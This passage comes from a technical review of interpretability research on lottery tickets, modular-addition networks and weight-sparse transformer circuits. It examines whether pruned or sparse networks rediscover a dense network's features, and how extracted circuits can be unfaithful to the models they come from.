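The mask destroyed many codes in the trained network but created codes in the untrained one. The untrained ticket's accuracy is hard to interpret on its own, because a network that always gives the more common answer can also score well above 50%. The new codes are more informative than the accuracy, and a small example shows where they come from.

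Each weight in W₁ affects a unit's response to many variables at once. Suppose a unit has four weights, and C₀ is such that they add multiples of these patterns to the unit's row in C₁:

(1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, −1, 1)

If the starting weights are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.6, the row is (0.2, 1.0, 1.2, −0.4), one error away from 4P. Removing the fourth weight gives (0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.2), an exact 4P code. Removing the first weight instead gives (−0.3, 0.5, 0.7, −0.9), which is two errors away.

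The fourth weight is the largest at the start, so a mask based on starting size would keep it. Magnitude pruning after training would remove it if training had shrunk it to nearly zero. Applying that mask to the starting weights then does part of the work of training in one step. Khan and colleagues suggested something similar about the concepts that appeared in their masked but untrained image network. Bebchuk and Shavit think this also explains "supermasks", which make a randomly weighted network fairly accurate without training.

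The trained dense network loses codes for a related reason. Its codes are sums over all of a unit's weights, including many small ones, so removing three quarters of the weights changes every sum.

After retraining, the pruned network's codes differed widely from the dense network's, although the two networks were almost equally accurate. Bebchuk and Shavit conclude that networks trained from the same starting point can reach high accuracy with quite different collections of codes. This result comes from a single run, so it is unclear how typical it is.

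### Tickets and random masks with equal budgets

A larger experiment averages over five seeds and three kinds of mixing matrix. It compares several networks that each have 256 non-zero first-layer weights. One has 16 densely connected units, and the others have 32 units at 50% sparsity. The reference is a dense network with 32 units and 512 first-layer weights.

Bebchuk and Shavit made the masks for these tickets by pruning once instead of in rounds. They chose which weights to remove using a score modelled on Optimal Brain Surgeon (OBS), rather than by magnitude. OBS is an older method that estimates how much the error would rise if a given weight were removed.

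In the table, "dense codes kept" is the share of the 32-unit dense network's codes that reappear in the same unit, for the same clause, with the same signs. The last column is the share of the dense network's final code locations that were already within one error of the right code before training.

| First layer | Accuracy | Number of codes | Dense codes kept | Close at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
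| 16 units, dense | 70.7% | 46 | – | – |
| 32 units, random mask | 73.6% | 98 | 20% | 46% |
| 32 units, ticket rewound to random weights | 76.7% | 107 | 53% | 67% |
| 32 units, ticket rewound to epoch 10 | 76.9% | 105 | 54% | 77% |
| 32 units, trained weights kept, no retraining | 76.1% | 112 | 63% | – |
| 32 units, trained weights kept, then fine-tuned | 79.0% | 119 | 61% | – |
| 32 units, dense (512 weights) | 77.1% | 106 | 100% | 59% |

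Part of the improvement over 16 units comes from width alone, since even a random mask raised accuracy by about three points. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, had found the same effect on this kind of task. They split each unit of a small network into two while holding the number of non-zero weights constant, and accuracy improved because fewer clauses had to share a unit. Accuracy improved most when they split the units by clause.

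The ticket gained another three points over the random mask and nearly matched the dense network. It also had almost the same number of codes, but only about half were the same codes in the same places. Similarly, in Frankle and Bau's ResNet-50, the number of concepts stayed about the same while many individual units changed.

The row for trained weights without retraining shows the effect of pruning alone. Removing half of the weights kept 63% of the dense codes, yet the total number of codes rose, so pruning must have created new codes as it broke old ones. The ticket rewound to random weights had 53% of the dense codes. Most of its difference from the dense network therefore seems to come from pruning rather than from relearning. But the codes that survive pruning may not be the ones that the ticket relearns, so we can't subtract one share from the other.

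The last column shows that, before training begins, the ticket's mask puts near-codes in the places where the dense network eventually had codes. In those places, the ticket's mask raised the share of near-codes from 59% to 67%, while the random mask gave only 46%. Over all locations, both masks gave the same share, 37%.

The experiment doesn't include a second dense network trained from the same starting weights, so we can't tell how much of the drop from 100% to 53% comes from pruning.

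Bebchuk and Shavit also tested reinitialised tickets, which combine a magnitude-pruning mask with new starting weights. The mask lost part of its advantage in both accuracy and number of codes, and masks chosen using the new starting weights became more competitive. They counted codes of the right kind but did not check whether these were the dense network's own, so the test does not show how many features a reinitialised ticket shares with that network. The result agrees with Evci and colleagues' finding that a mask works best with the weights from its own training run.

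### The same family in a different row

Retraining a ticket can move a code from one unit to another. In the illustrated run, a single unit in the masked starting state had 4P codes for four clauses, and one of those codes moved to another unit during retraining. Bebchuk and Shavit call the code for a particular clause a family, whichever unit carries it. They argue that a ticket preserves families, and that the row in C₁ where a family appears is incidental.

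A code might have to move because of crowding. Suppose one unit has a bias of −3 and a weight of 1 for each variable in two four-variable clauses. If one clause is fully on and the other is off, the weighted inputs sum to 4 and the unit outputs 1. It also outputs 1 if two variables in each clause are on, although neither clause is complete. With more clauses in the unit, more combinations cause such false positives, and other units have to cancel them.

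The training records fit this explanation. Locations that ended with exact codes had usually started closer to them, but many locations that started equally close never became codes. These failures were more common in units with more near-codes for other clauses. Some other locations started further away and quickly became codes, so starting distance alone does not determine whether a location becomes a code. The link between failure and competing near-codes is a correlation. A direct test would add near-codes to a unit, or remove them, and see whether the outcome changed.

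The claim about families is that tickets reach level 4 on the scale of sameness (the same features) more often than level 5 (the same features in the same units). Bebchuk and Shavit found that tickets recovered more families than codes in the same row. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a code in the same row also counts as a match for its family, which makes the result partly true by definition.

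Chance matches also matter more for families. With random signs, a unit matches 4P for a given clause one time in 16. If 16 units have positive output weights, there is a 64% chance that at least one matches before any training. A stricter threshold τ would lower this chance, but training raises it, because any network that solves the task has to detect its clauses somehow. A second dense network with a new seed might therefore recover most of the same families too.

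### What depends on knowing the codes

Bebchuk and Shavit can measure all this because they know the clauses and have a good idea of the codes before they start. The table shows which findings require this knowledge.

| Finding | Knowledge required |
|---|---|
| The ticket is more accurate than a random mask with the same budget | none |
| Removing one weight changes a unit's response to many variables | the mixing matrix C₀ |
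| The ticket keeps 53% of the dense codes in the same units | clauses and codes |
| Codes move to less crowded units | clauses and codes |
| The masked starting state is already close to the final codes | clauses and codes |
| Masks chosen by distance to the codes make good tickets | clauses and codes |

Researchers could establish a weaker form of the third finding without the codes by correlating each unit's row in C₁ between the dense network and the ticket. This would show whether the unit still responds to the same variables. The claim about families requires the codes because it relies on recognising the same code in a different unit, which a correlation between matching rows would miss.

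The last finding is partly circular. Bebchuk and Shavit's tickets had more exact codes than those from most other methods, but this is expected because they ranked locations by their distance to the codes and built masks from the best ones. Accuracy is a more independent test, and the new masks only narrowly beat masks based on weight size during training. Once the hidden layer had 128 to 256 units, every way of choosing a mask gave nearly perfect accuracy.

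The list of two codes is also incomplete, because trained sparse networks contained patterns with three positive weights and one negative, two of each, or four negative. A distance based on 4P and 3N1P would count these as failed codes. Bebchuk and Shavit also did not remove individual codes to test whether the network relied on them. The dense network in the equal-budget comparison was only 77% accurate, so some of its codes may have contributed little.

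They describe their network as a model organism, like the laboratory mouse, and do not claim that the same codes exist in other architectures. They do expect that in other architectures, too, a mask creates a new starting set of features and training sharpens some of them. Testing this in larger networks would probably require finding the features first, with sparse autoencoders or a similar method. Adler and colleagues speculate that approximate versions of logical formulas underlie many of the complex computations in neural networks. If they are right, the toy task is less artificial than it seems, but there is no known list of clauses to check for in image classifiers and language models.

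### Modular addition

Modular addition is a less artificial test because researchers did not design the features. The network receives two whole numbers, a and b, and returns the remainder of their sum divided by a fixed number p. With p = 12, as on a clock, 10 + 3 gives 1.

Small networks commonly learn to do this with waves. They place the numbers around a circle, so that a has the coordinates

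(cos(2πka/p), sin(2πka/p))

Here k is the frequency, the number of times the sequence goes around the circle as a runs from 0 to p. Several frequencies operate side by side, and in the simplest account the score for each candidate answer c is

Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Every term in the sum equals 1 when c is correct. One frequency would be enough in principle, but with p = 67 the best wrong answer would score 0.996, and a little noise could push it above the correct one. Different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, so summing a few of them widens the gap between the correct answer and the rest.

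The frequencies are countable features. With p = 67, there are 33 possible frequencies, and a network can succeed with a few of them. Two networks may therefore share either their method or their frequencies without sharing the other.

### Grokked tickets

Networks that learn modular addition often memorise the training examples first and solve new ones only much later, a delay known as grokking. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, tested whether a ticket could skip the delay. They trained a network with 48 hidden units on 40% of the examples with modulus p = 67 until it also solved the rest, and removed the smallest 60% of its weights. They reset the remaining weights to their random starting values and retrained them. They call the result a grokked ticket.

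The ticket's accuracy on new examples rose at almost the same time as its training accuracy. Tickets taken before about epoch 25,000, when the dense network had not yet fully generalised, did not fully generalise either. The mask must therefore contain information that appears only once the network has found the general solution. Tickets also shortened the delay before generalisation in a transformer and on several other tasks, including MNIST.

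Two controls rule out simpler explanations. Dense networks whose starting weights were scaled down to the ticket's total size still did worse than the ticket. Networks with equally sparse masks chosen at random, or by three methods that prune before training, did worse than the dense network. These sparse networks used the same starting weights as the ticket, so the ticket's advantage came from which weights it kept.

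Minegishi and colleagues then looked for waves in the weights. They measured how widely each network's weights spread over the frequencies with an entropy,

FE = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where the pᵢ are the normalised strengths of the frequency components. A low value means that a few frequencies dominate. The ticket reached low values much earlier than the dense network, and its weights were visibly wavy by epoch 2,000, when the dense network's still looked random. The mask itself had a periodic pattern, which the random masks and the masks from the other pruning methods lacked.

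This makes it very likely that the ticket learns the same kind of feature as the dense network, but the ticket may use different frequencies. A network that relies equally on frequencies 3, 17 and 26 has the same entropy as one that relies equally on 5, 11 and 30. The entropy also doesn't measure how the later layers combine the waves, so the circuits may differ too.

The periodic mask suggests that the dense network's frequencies might carry over to the ticket. Weights that follow a wave are smallest where the wave crosses zero, so magnitude pruning would remove them at regular intervals set by the wave's frequency. Even a reinitialised ticket could then be biased towards the dense network's frequencies. Minegishi and colleagues' controls changed the mask or the size of the weights, so they do not test a ticket's mask with new random weights.

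### How the starting weights choose a frequency

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how a dense network comes to use particular frequencies. Random starting weights contain a little of every frequency, and the frequencies compete within each unit. They call this a "lottery ticket mechanism", although it involves no pruning.

For each frequency, a unit has a wave in its incoming weights with phase φ and one in its outgoing weights with phase ψ. (The phase is how far the wave is shifted.) The mismatch between them is

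D = 2φ − ψ

Each wave's growth rate depends on cos D, and training gradually moves D towards zero. A frequency that starts strong and well aligned grows faster and faster until it dominates the unit. He and colleagues proved this for a simplified network with small starting weights and a squared activation function, and also observed single-frequency units in ReLU networks.

If the same competition takes place in a ticket, rewinding should favour the dense network's frequencies, because the starting weights are the same. But the mask changes the mix of frequencies in those weights, just as it changes the codes in C₁, so a different frequency might start out strongest in a unit. Whether this happens will depend on how well the gaps in the mask match the frequency that won in the dense network. A reinitialised ticket has new random weights in every unit, so only the mask can bias it towards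 the dense network's frequencies.

The theory may also explain why grokked tickets generalise so soon. He and colleagues argue that a dense network first memorises the data with a mixture of frequencies, and that weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, later removes the weaker ones. A mask taken after this stage might do much of that removal before the ticket is trained. Minegishi and colleagues found that a ticket with 81% of its weights removed generalised fully without weight decay, which fits this explanation.

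The 512 units in He and colleagues' network with p = 23 together covered all 11 possible frequencies. Any two networks of that kind share every frequency, so finding the same set in a ticket would not be evidence that the ticket inherited it from the dense network. As with the families in the clause task, the comparison is informative only if the network is too narrow to cover every frequency, or if the frequencies are matched unit by unit.

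### Different algorithms with perfect accuracy

Two networks that use the same frequencies could still have different circuits. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained dense networks on modular addition with p = 59 and described two algorithms that both place numbers on circles.

The first, called Clock, adds the angles of a and b, as a clock hand does when it moves on from one hour by a number of hours. This requires the network to multiply its inputs, which a transformer's attention mechanism can do. The second, called Pizza, has these steps:

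1. Take the midpoint between a and b on the circle. It lies in the direction of half their summed angle, or directly opposite.
2. Double that angle, which the network can do approximately with absolute values. This removes the ambiguity about direction.
3. Compare the result with each candidate answer.

For one frequency, with w = 2πk/p, the scores are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

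The extra factor in Pizza is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so the algorithm can't distinguish the two sums, 8 and 10. A network needs several frequencies to cover such cases. When Zhong and colleagues kept only the three main circles of a Pizza network, its accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 100% for a Clock network cut down in the same way.

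Which algorithm a network learned depended on its architecture. Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary attention with a fixed version that gives every input equal weight, and the learned algorithm switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention increased. Wider networks switched at a higher share. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained arranged the numbers in circles, and the others formed lines or more complicated curves.

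Pruning might therefore change which algorithm a network learns. A mask that prunes the attention weights more heavily than the other layers, or less heavily, might affect whether the network learns Clock or Pizza. A ticket that started near the boundary between the two could then reach perfect accuracy using a different algorithm from its parent. Zhong and colleagues trained only dense networks, so this remains a conjecture.

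### Are Clock and Pizza really different?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later disputed this distinction in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They relabelled the inputs to put every unit on a common frequency, and found that units from the two types of network then looked almost identical. They describe both types as using versions of one method, in which each group of units narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates and the groups together identify the correct one.

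Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, made the case in more detail. They grouped the first-layer units by frequency and modelled the input to each unit as

cos(2πka/p + φ₁) + cos(2πkb/p + φ₂)

If φ₁ and φ₂ are equal in every unit, the group's activity fills a flat disc, as in Pizza. If they vary independently, it forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Under the model, Clock's circle cannot arise at this stage. In two networks published by Zhong and colleagues, one of each type, two dimensions explained more than 99% of a group's variance and the shape was a disc. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with ordinary attention and those with fixed attention had very similar phases, though the small difference was statistically significant. Only a network that received a and b separately, rather than added together,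 clearly differed, and it formed a torus.

The reply is convincing about the first layer, but it does not show that the networks are interchangeable. Zhong and colleagues compared outputs and gradients, and the networks' different accuracies with only three circles still need an explanation. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the middle step, the doubling of angles, only by trying every input, without showing how the units achieve it.

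For pruning, the most important limitation is that both replies compare the shape of a representation while ignoring its frequency, so two networks with no frequency in common could count as equivalent. That is reasonable for testing whether networks learn one general method. But a ticket could use the same method as its parent network with entirely different frequencies, and by the standard used for the clause task, it would then have kept none of its parent's features.

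*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) provides most of the methods needed for a proper test, although it compares dense networks trained by different learning rules. It ranks each network's frequencies by strength, keeps or removes the strongest, and measures the effect on accuracy, with randomly chosen frequencies as a control. Networks that differ only in their random starting weights provide the baseline. Researchers could apply these methods to a narrow dense network, its winning ticket, a reinitialised ticket and a random sparse network. If removing the dense network's main frequencies reduced the winning ticket's accuracy as much as the dense network's, but reduced the accuracy of a dense network from another seed much less, the ticket would have relearned the original network's features.

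## Circuits in sparse language models

Clause detection and modular addition are simple enough that researchers know what a circuit for them should look like. In language models, researchers usually have to search for the circuit, and they can find one that performs the task but that the model doesn't use. This makes it harder to show that a sparse model has rediscovered a dense model's circuit, because they have to show that both models rely on it and that the sparse model learned it without inheriting it from the dense one.

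The most detailed circuits in sparse language models come from networks that were sparse for much of their training, not from winning tickets. These circuits still show what comparing circuits involves and how it can go wrong.

### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Attention layers move information between tokens, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are layers of ordinary neurons, process each token separately.

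After every training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept fell from 100% at the start to its target halfway through training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. The optimiser still computed updates for the weights at zero, so a connection could return if its update was large enough. In most places in the network, only about a quarter of the activations could be non-zero.

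To find circuits, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. They then froze the weights and learned a second mask, this time over nodes. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one entry of the residual stream. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. The search for a mask minimises

task loss + λ × number of nodes kept

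where λ sets the cost of keeping a node. Deleted nodes stay fixed at their average activation over the training data, a method known as mean ablation. Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for a typical right answer. They did not retrain the model under this mask, so the result describes one trained network and is not a ticket.

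### A circuit that closes strings

In one task, the model sees code with an unfinished string and has to close it with a single or a double quotation mark, whichever matches the opening one. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. The first MLP layer reads the token that opens the string. One neuron, the quote detector, is positive for both kinds of mark. Another records the type, with a positive value for double marks and a negative one for single marks.
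2. A later attention head decides which earlier token to read from. Each earlier token has a key, which here comes from the quote detector. The head multiplies it by the current token's query, which is always about the same positive number, so the opening mark gets most of the attention.
3. The head copies a value from that token, which comes from the neuron that records the type. A positive value makes a double mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single mark more likely.

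Suppose the query times the key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at each of the 19 other tokens. The opening mark then receives e⁵ / (e⁵ + 19), or 89%, of the attention. If the copied value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for any other token, the head outputs 0.89 for a double mark and −0.89 for a single mark.

Two neurons, one query-key channel, and one value channel perform this computation. They have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues also examined the circuit's nodes on ordinary code and found that only some kept a single meaning. A component can do different things in different tasks, and a later paper, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, addresses this problem for individual weights.

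### Smaller circuits at equal loss

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted code about equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller, averaged over the tasks. Removing only a circuit's few nodes from the sparse model severely damaged its performance, so those nodes were necessary.

The size ratio doesn't show whether the two models use different algorithms. The dense model might follow the same steps but spread each variable over many neurons, as superposition would predict, or it might solve the tasks in another way. Circuit size also depends on the search method. *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) found smaller circuits by replacing each deleted component with the constant that does the least damage. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues)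 reports that MLP neurons in dense language models give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. Circuits in dense models may therefore be less tangled than the 16-fold ratio suggests.

Comparing circuits edge by edge is difficult because a dense model has many connections it does not need. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* shows this in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The paper rewrites the transformer as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to an output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Such connections arise because many features share the same small residual stream.

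Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, but the connections that helped the model still outnumbered the original transformer's parameters. A sparse network of the same size could not give each of these connections its own weight, so it would have to drop some or let them share weights, as the dense model does. Finding the dense model's largest connections is therefore not enough to tell which ones a sparse circuit should match.

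### Bridges between a sparse and a dense model

To connect the two kinds of model directly, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one. Before every attention and MLP layer, a bridge translates between the two residual streams. Its encoder f predicts the sparse activations h_S from the dense activations h_D, and its decoder g does the reverse. In addition to predicting code, training reduces:

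- the errors of f(h_D) as a prediction of h_S, and of g(h_S) as a prediction of h_D
- the KL divergence between the dense model's output and that of a hybrid with dense early layers and sparse later ones
- the same divergence for a hybrid with sparse early layers and dense later ones

The hybrids resemble the stitching test, but here the sparse model's own weights also adapt to the dense model.

The researchers then chose one channel from a sparse circuit and translated a change in it into a change in the dense model's activations:

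Δh_D = s × (a′ − a) × r

Here a is the channel's activation on the prompt, a′ is its activation on a contrasting prompt, and r is the direction in the dense model that the bridge assigns to the channel. The strength s runs from 0 to 1.

In the first test, the dense model had to close a double-quoted string. Shifting the channel for quote type towards its single-quote value steeply raised the probability of a single quote mark. In the second test, the code ended in "return True", which should be followed by a new line. The channel for this test distinguished lines that begin with words such as "if" or "while", which end in a colon. Shifting it raised the probability of a colon, though less steeply.

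Both tests suggest that the dense model has a direction for the property and that its later layers use that direction. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but each test concerns only one variable in a circuit. Any model that closes strings correctly has to store the type of quotation mark somewhere. The tests don't show that the dense model computes the type with a similar neuron or copies it with a single attention head. The sparse model also learned to match the dense model's activations, so the two models did not reach this agreement independently.

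Other methods that replace a dense model with a more readable one can misrepresent the steps of the dense model's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests one such method on a toy model with a known logical circuit. The replacement matched the toy model's behaviour but used a sum of one-step shortcuts instead of the original chain of several steps. Bridges at every layer should make such shortcuts harder to learn, since the sparse model must also match the dense model's intermediate activations. Testing bridges on a dense model with a known circuit would show how well they prevent shortcuts.

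### Evidence for shared motifs

Gao and colleagues think it plausible that sparse and dense transformers share circuit motifs, patterns of computation that recur across models. They offer only preliminary evidence, a plot of each model's loss on individual tokens. The losses of sparse and dense models were strongly correlated, about as much as those of two dense models with different seeds.

The comparison includes a seed baseline, but it measures behaviour and provides little evidence about circuits. Much of the correlation probably comes from the data, because the bracket that closes a short list is easier to predict than the name of a new variable, whatever algorithm a model uses.

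Gao and colleagues' sparse model determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Two opening brackets among 40 tokens therefore give the same average, 0.05, as one among 20. From this, the researchers predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

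The dense model's failure on long lists is better evidence of a shared algorithm because it was predicted from the sparse model's circuit. However, a dense model that tracks brackets in some other way might also fail on long lists. A stricter test would check whether the dense model's errors depend on the ratio of brackets to tokens, independently of list length.

### What carries over to tickets

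The readable neurons and small circuits in Gao and colleagues' models may not appear in an ordinary winning ticket, because the models were trained differently and are much sparser than most tickets. Gao and colleagues removed weights gradually within one training run, as Evci and colleagues did to make their pruning solutions, and never rewound the remaining weights. A neuron with 2,048 possible inputs keeps about 205 of them at 90% sparsity but only about two at 99.9%, although Gao and colleagues' training rule was meant to leave each neuron at least four.

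The same circuit search and interventions could be used on lottery tickets almost unchanged. In one respect, a sparse model trained on its own would be better evidence of rediscovery than a ticket. It inherits neither a mask nor starting weights from the dense model, so if it learned the same circuit, inheritance could not be the explanation. Gao and colleagues found their quote-closing circuit in such a model, but they did not identify the corresponding neurons and connections in a dense one.

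### Known features in a dense copy

Another kind of sparse model makes it possible to follow known features into a dense network. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer transformer on short children's stories. Its weights are dense, but only a few of its neurons can be active at once:

MLP(x) = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

In the main model, each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, and TopK keeps at most eight of them active for any token. This activation sparsity differs from weight sparsity. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains that weight sparsity leads directly to sparse circuits if we treat neurons and residual channels as the features.

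The sparse model's neurons are unusually easy to describe. Korznikov and colleagues had a language model write a description of each of 100 neurons and use it to predict when that neuron would be active. The predictions were right 87% of the time, against 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. They also found small circuits for single predictions. For a sentence about a hungry boy looking for something to do, 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of its original probability.

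They then trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse MLP layers, and measured how active each dense neuron was, on average, whenever a given sparse neuron was active. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with a typical sparse neuron. Conversely, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of what a typical dense neuron responded to. This is close to the 160 expected from the layer sizes if each of the 8,192 sparse neurons corresponds to 20 of the 1,024 dense neurons.

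One dense neuron combined four unrelated sparse neurons, involving body parts, verbs after "they", phrases with "together", and expressions of time. Comparing individual neurons would find hardly any of the original features in the dense copy, even though the copy reproduced about 92% of the variation in the layer's output. The mixing was systematic, in that sparse neurons that were often active together tended to share dense neurons. A dense neuron's weights also resembled a weighted average of the weights of the sparse neurons it combined, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled neurons.

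The experiment shows that compression can put known features into superposition while preserving most of what the layer computes. It doesn't show that a dense language model trained on its own would learn those features, because the dense MLP learned to copy the sparse one. Korznikov and colleagues also trained all 35 of their models with the same random seed and data order, so we don't know whether a second sparse model would learn the same neurons.

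They did test whether standard methods can recover the known neurons from the sparse layer itself. They compared each neuron's output direction with the closest direction that a sparse autoencoder had found. The average cosine similarity was 0.47, well below the 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose required for a match. A transcoder, which learns to predict the layer's output from its input, reached 0.71. The autoencoder's low score is another sign that autoencoders can miss features a network has.

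The sparsity constraint itself may also produce easily described features, whether or not the dense model uses them. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) forced a transformer's activations through a sparse code whose directions they had fixed in advance. In several tests, the resulting features matched or beat those from an autoencoder on a dense model. Their working hypothesis is that almost any large set of nearly perpendicular directions would work. If so, finding easily described features in a sparse model is weak evidence that the dense model uses the same ones.

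### Many circuits for one network

Even if a search finds a working circuit in both networks, each may contain many others that work equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated this with networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Two ways to compute it are

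(x or y) and not (x and y)

(x and not y) or (y and not x)

The network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR perfectly. Méloux and colleagues removed every possible combination of nodes and edges and checked whether the remaining circuit still computed XOR. For each circuit that did, they listed the ways to assign logical operations such as "and" and "or" to its units.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction. They started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that could implement each one. A candidate algorithm passed if replacing one of its intermediate values with the value from another input always had the same effect as the corresponding change in the network.

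| What they counted in one XOR network | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Average number of logical interpretations per circuit | 535.8 |
| Circuit interpretations in total | 45,543 |
| Ways to locate the two candidate algorithms in the network | 159 |

Both candidate algorithms passed the swapping test perfectly, so the test could not determine which one the network used. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different network sizes, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two units per hidden layer to about 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one interpretation.

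Some of the circuits counted may not differ in ways that matter. A circuit only had to give the right answer, not reproduce the network's numerical output, and adding an unneeded unit to a perfect circuit can produce another perfect one. Stricter criteria would reduce the number. Training one network on several logical operations also reduced it, up to about four operations, which suggests that learning more operations leaves less room for alternative circuits. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

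Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations can be acceptable for predicting or controlling a model. A claim of rediscovery is more demanding because it refers to a particular circuit. If a researcher compares one circuit from a ticket with 85 from the dense network, and each comparison independently has a 1% chance of looking like a match, the chance of at least one match is 57%. Choosing the smallest circuit in each network reduces the number of comparisons, but Méloux and colleagues found that selecting for simplicity still left more than one explanation. The smallest circuit may also differ from the one the network relies on.

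### Circuits the model does not use

The method that Gao and colleagues used to extract circuits has been criticised for this reason. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained two-layer models with sparse weights on simple stories and repeated the search for circuits. The circuits were usually smaller than in a dense model and looked easy to interpret, which largely confirmed the original result. He then tested whether they were faithful, meaning that they worked the same way as the full sparse model.

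The clearest failure involved pronouns. Given "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the model should continue with "him", because the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's. These rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it could not have used the second rule alone. Of 100 searches, 77 met the target loss, and many of the resulting circuits followed only the second rule.

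In another test, Drori searched for a circuit that continued sentences about men with "is" and sentences about women with "when". The model had no reason to do this, but the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes with more than 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes. Some nodes also changed meaning between the full model and the extracted circuit. One responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the circuit. In a third case, the full model attended mainly to the name, while the circuit spread its attention evenly and relied on values that were large only at names.

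These results concern the search for circuits and are only weak evidence about whether sparse training is worthwhile. They also depend partly on Drori's choices, such as setting deleted nodes to zero instead of to their averages (mean ablation). He did this because it gave smaller circuits, but later suggested that mean ablation might have been more faithful. One commenter was surprised that zeroing gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite, but called the evidence that nodes change roles very clear.

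Drori also found that a small circuit can look better than it is because the model rescales its activations before the final output, which can amplify a weak signal for the right answer. When he fixed the scaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. Fixing the scaling improved the pronoun results in a larger model but worsened them in a smaller one, so it did not solve the problem.

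Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits fail a stricter standard called causal scrubbing, which requires that a node outside the circuit can take any value it normally has, not just its average, without affecting the result. They argued that fixing nodes at their averages should usually make a circuit perform worse, not better, and that removing a circuit from the model confirms its importance. The second point only partly answers Drori, because a node can be important to the model and still play a different part in the extracted circuit.

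Another comment on Drori's post explained how a search can find a circuit for almost any task. Suppose three nodes send x, z and −z to the output. The full model adds them and returns x, because z and −z cancel. Keeping only the second node gives a circuit that returns z, which the full model never does. The commenter recommended letting an adversary choose which deleted nodes to restore. Restoring the third node would change the circuit's output from z to 0, showing that the circuit is unfaithful. However, the adversary needs some restrictions, or it can also break faithful circuits by exploiting random noise.

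In the discussion, one commenter asked whether finding a working circuit among so many possibilities was just the lottery ticket hypothesis. The reply was that lottery tickets, unlike supermasks, need training after pruning. An extracted circuit is closer to a supermask, because the search chooses which parts to keep without changing any weights. An untrained network is therefore a useful control. If the same search finds an equally small and accurate circuit there, finding one in a trained network is little evidence that training produced it.

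### Tests for a rediscovery claim

A study that claims a ticket has relearned a dense network's circuit should first show that each circuit is faithful to its own network. Each circuit should reproduce its network's outputs, including mistakes, on inputs that were not used to find the circuit, especially those for which rival rules predict different outputs, such as Drori's sentences with two names of the same gender.

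Interventions should then have the same effects in both networks. Let v be a node or direction in the dense network and v′ its counterpart in the ticket. For a pair of inputs b and s, run both networks on b but give v and v′ the values they have on s. The agreement is the share of pairs for which

y_D(b, v ← s) = y_T(b, v′ ← s)

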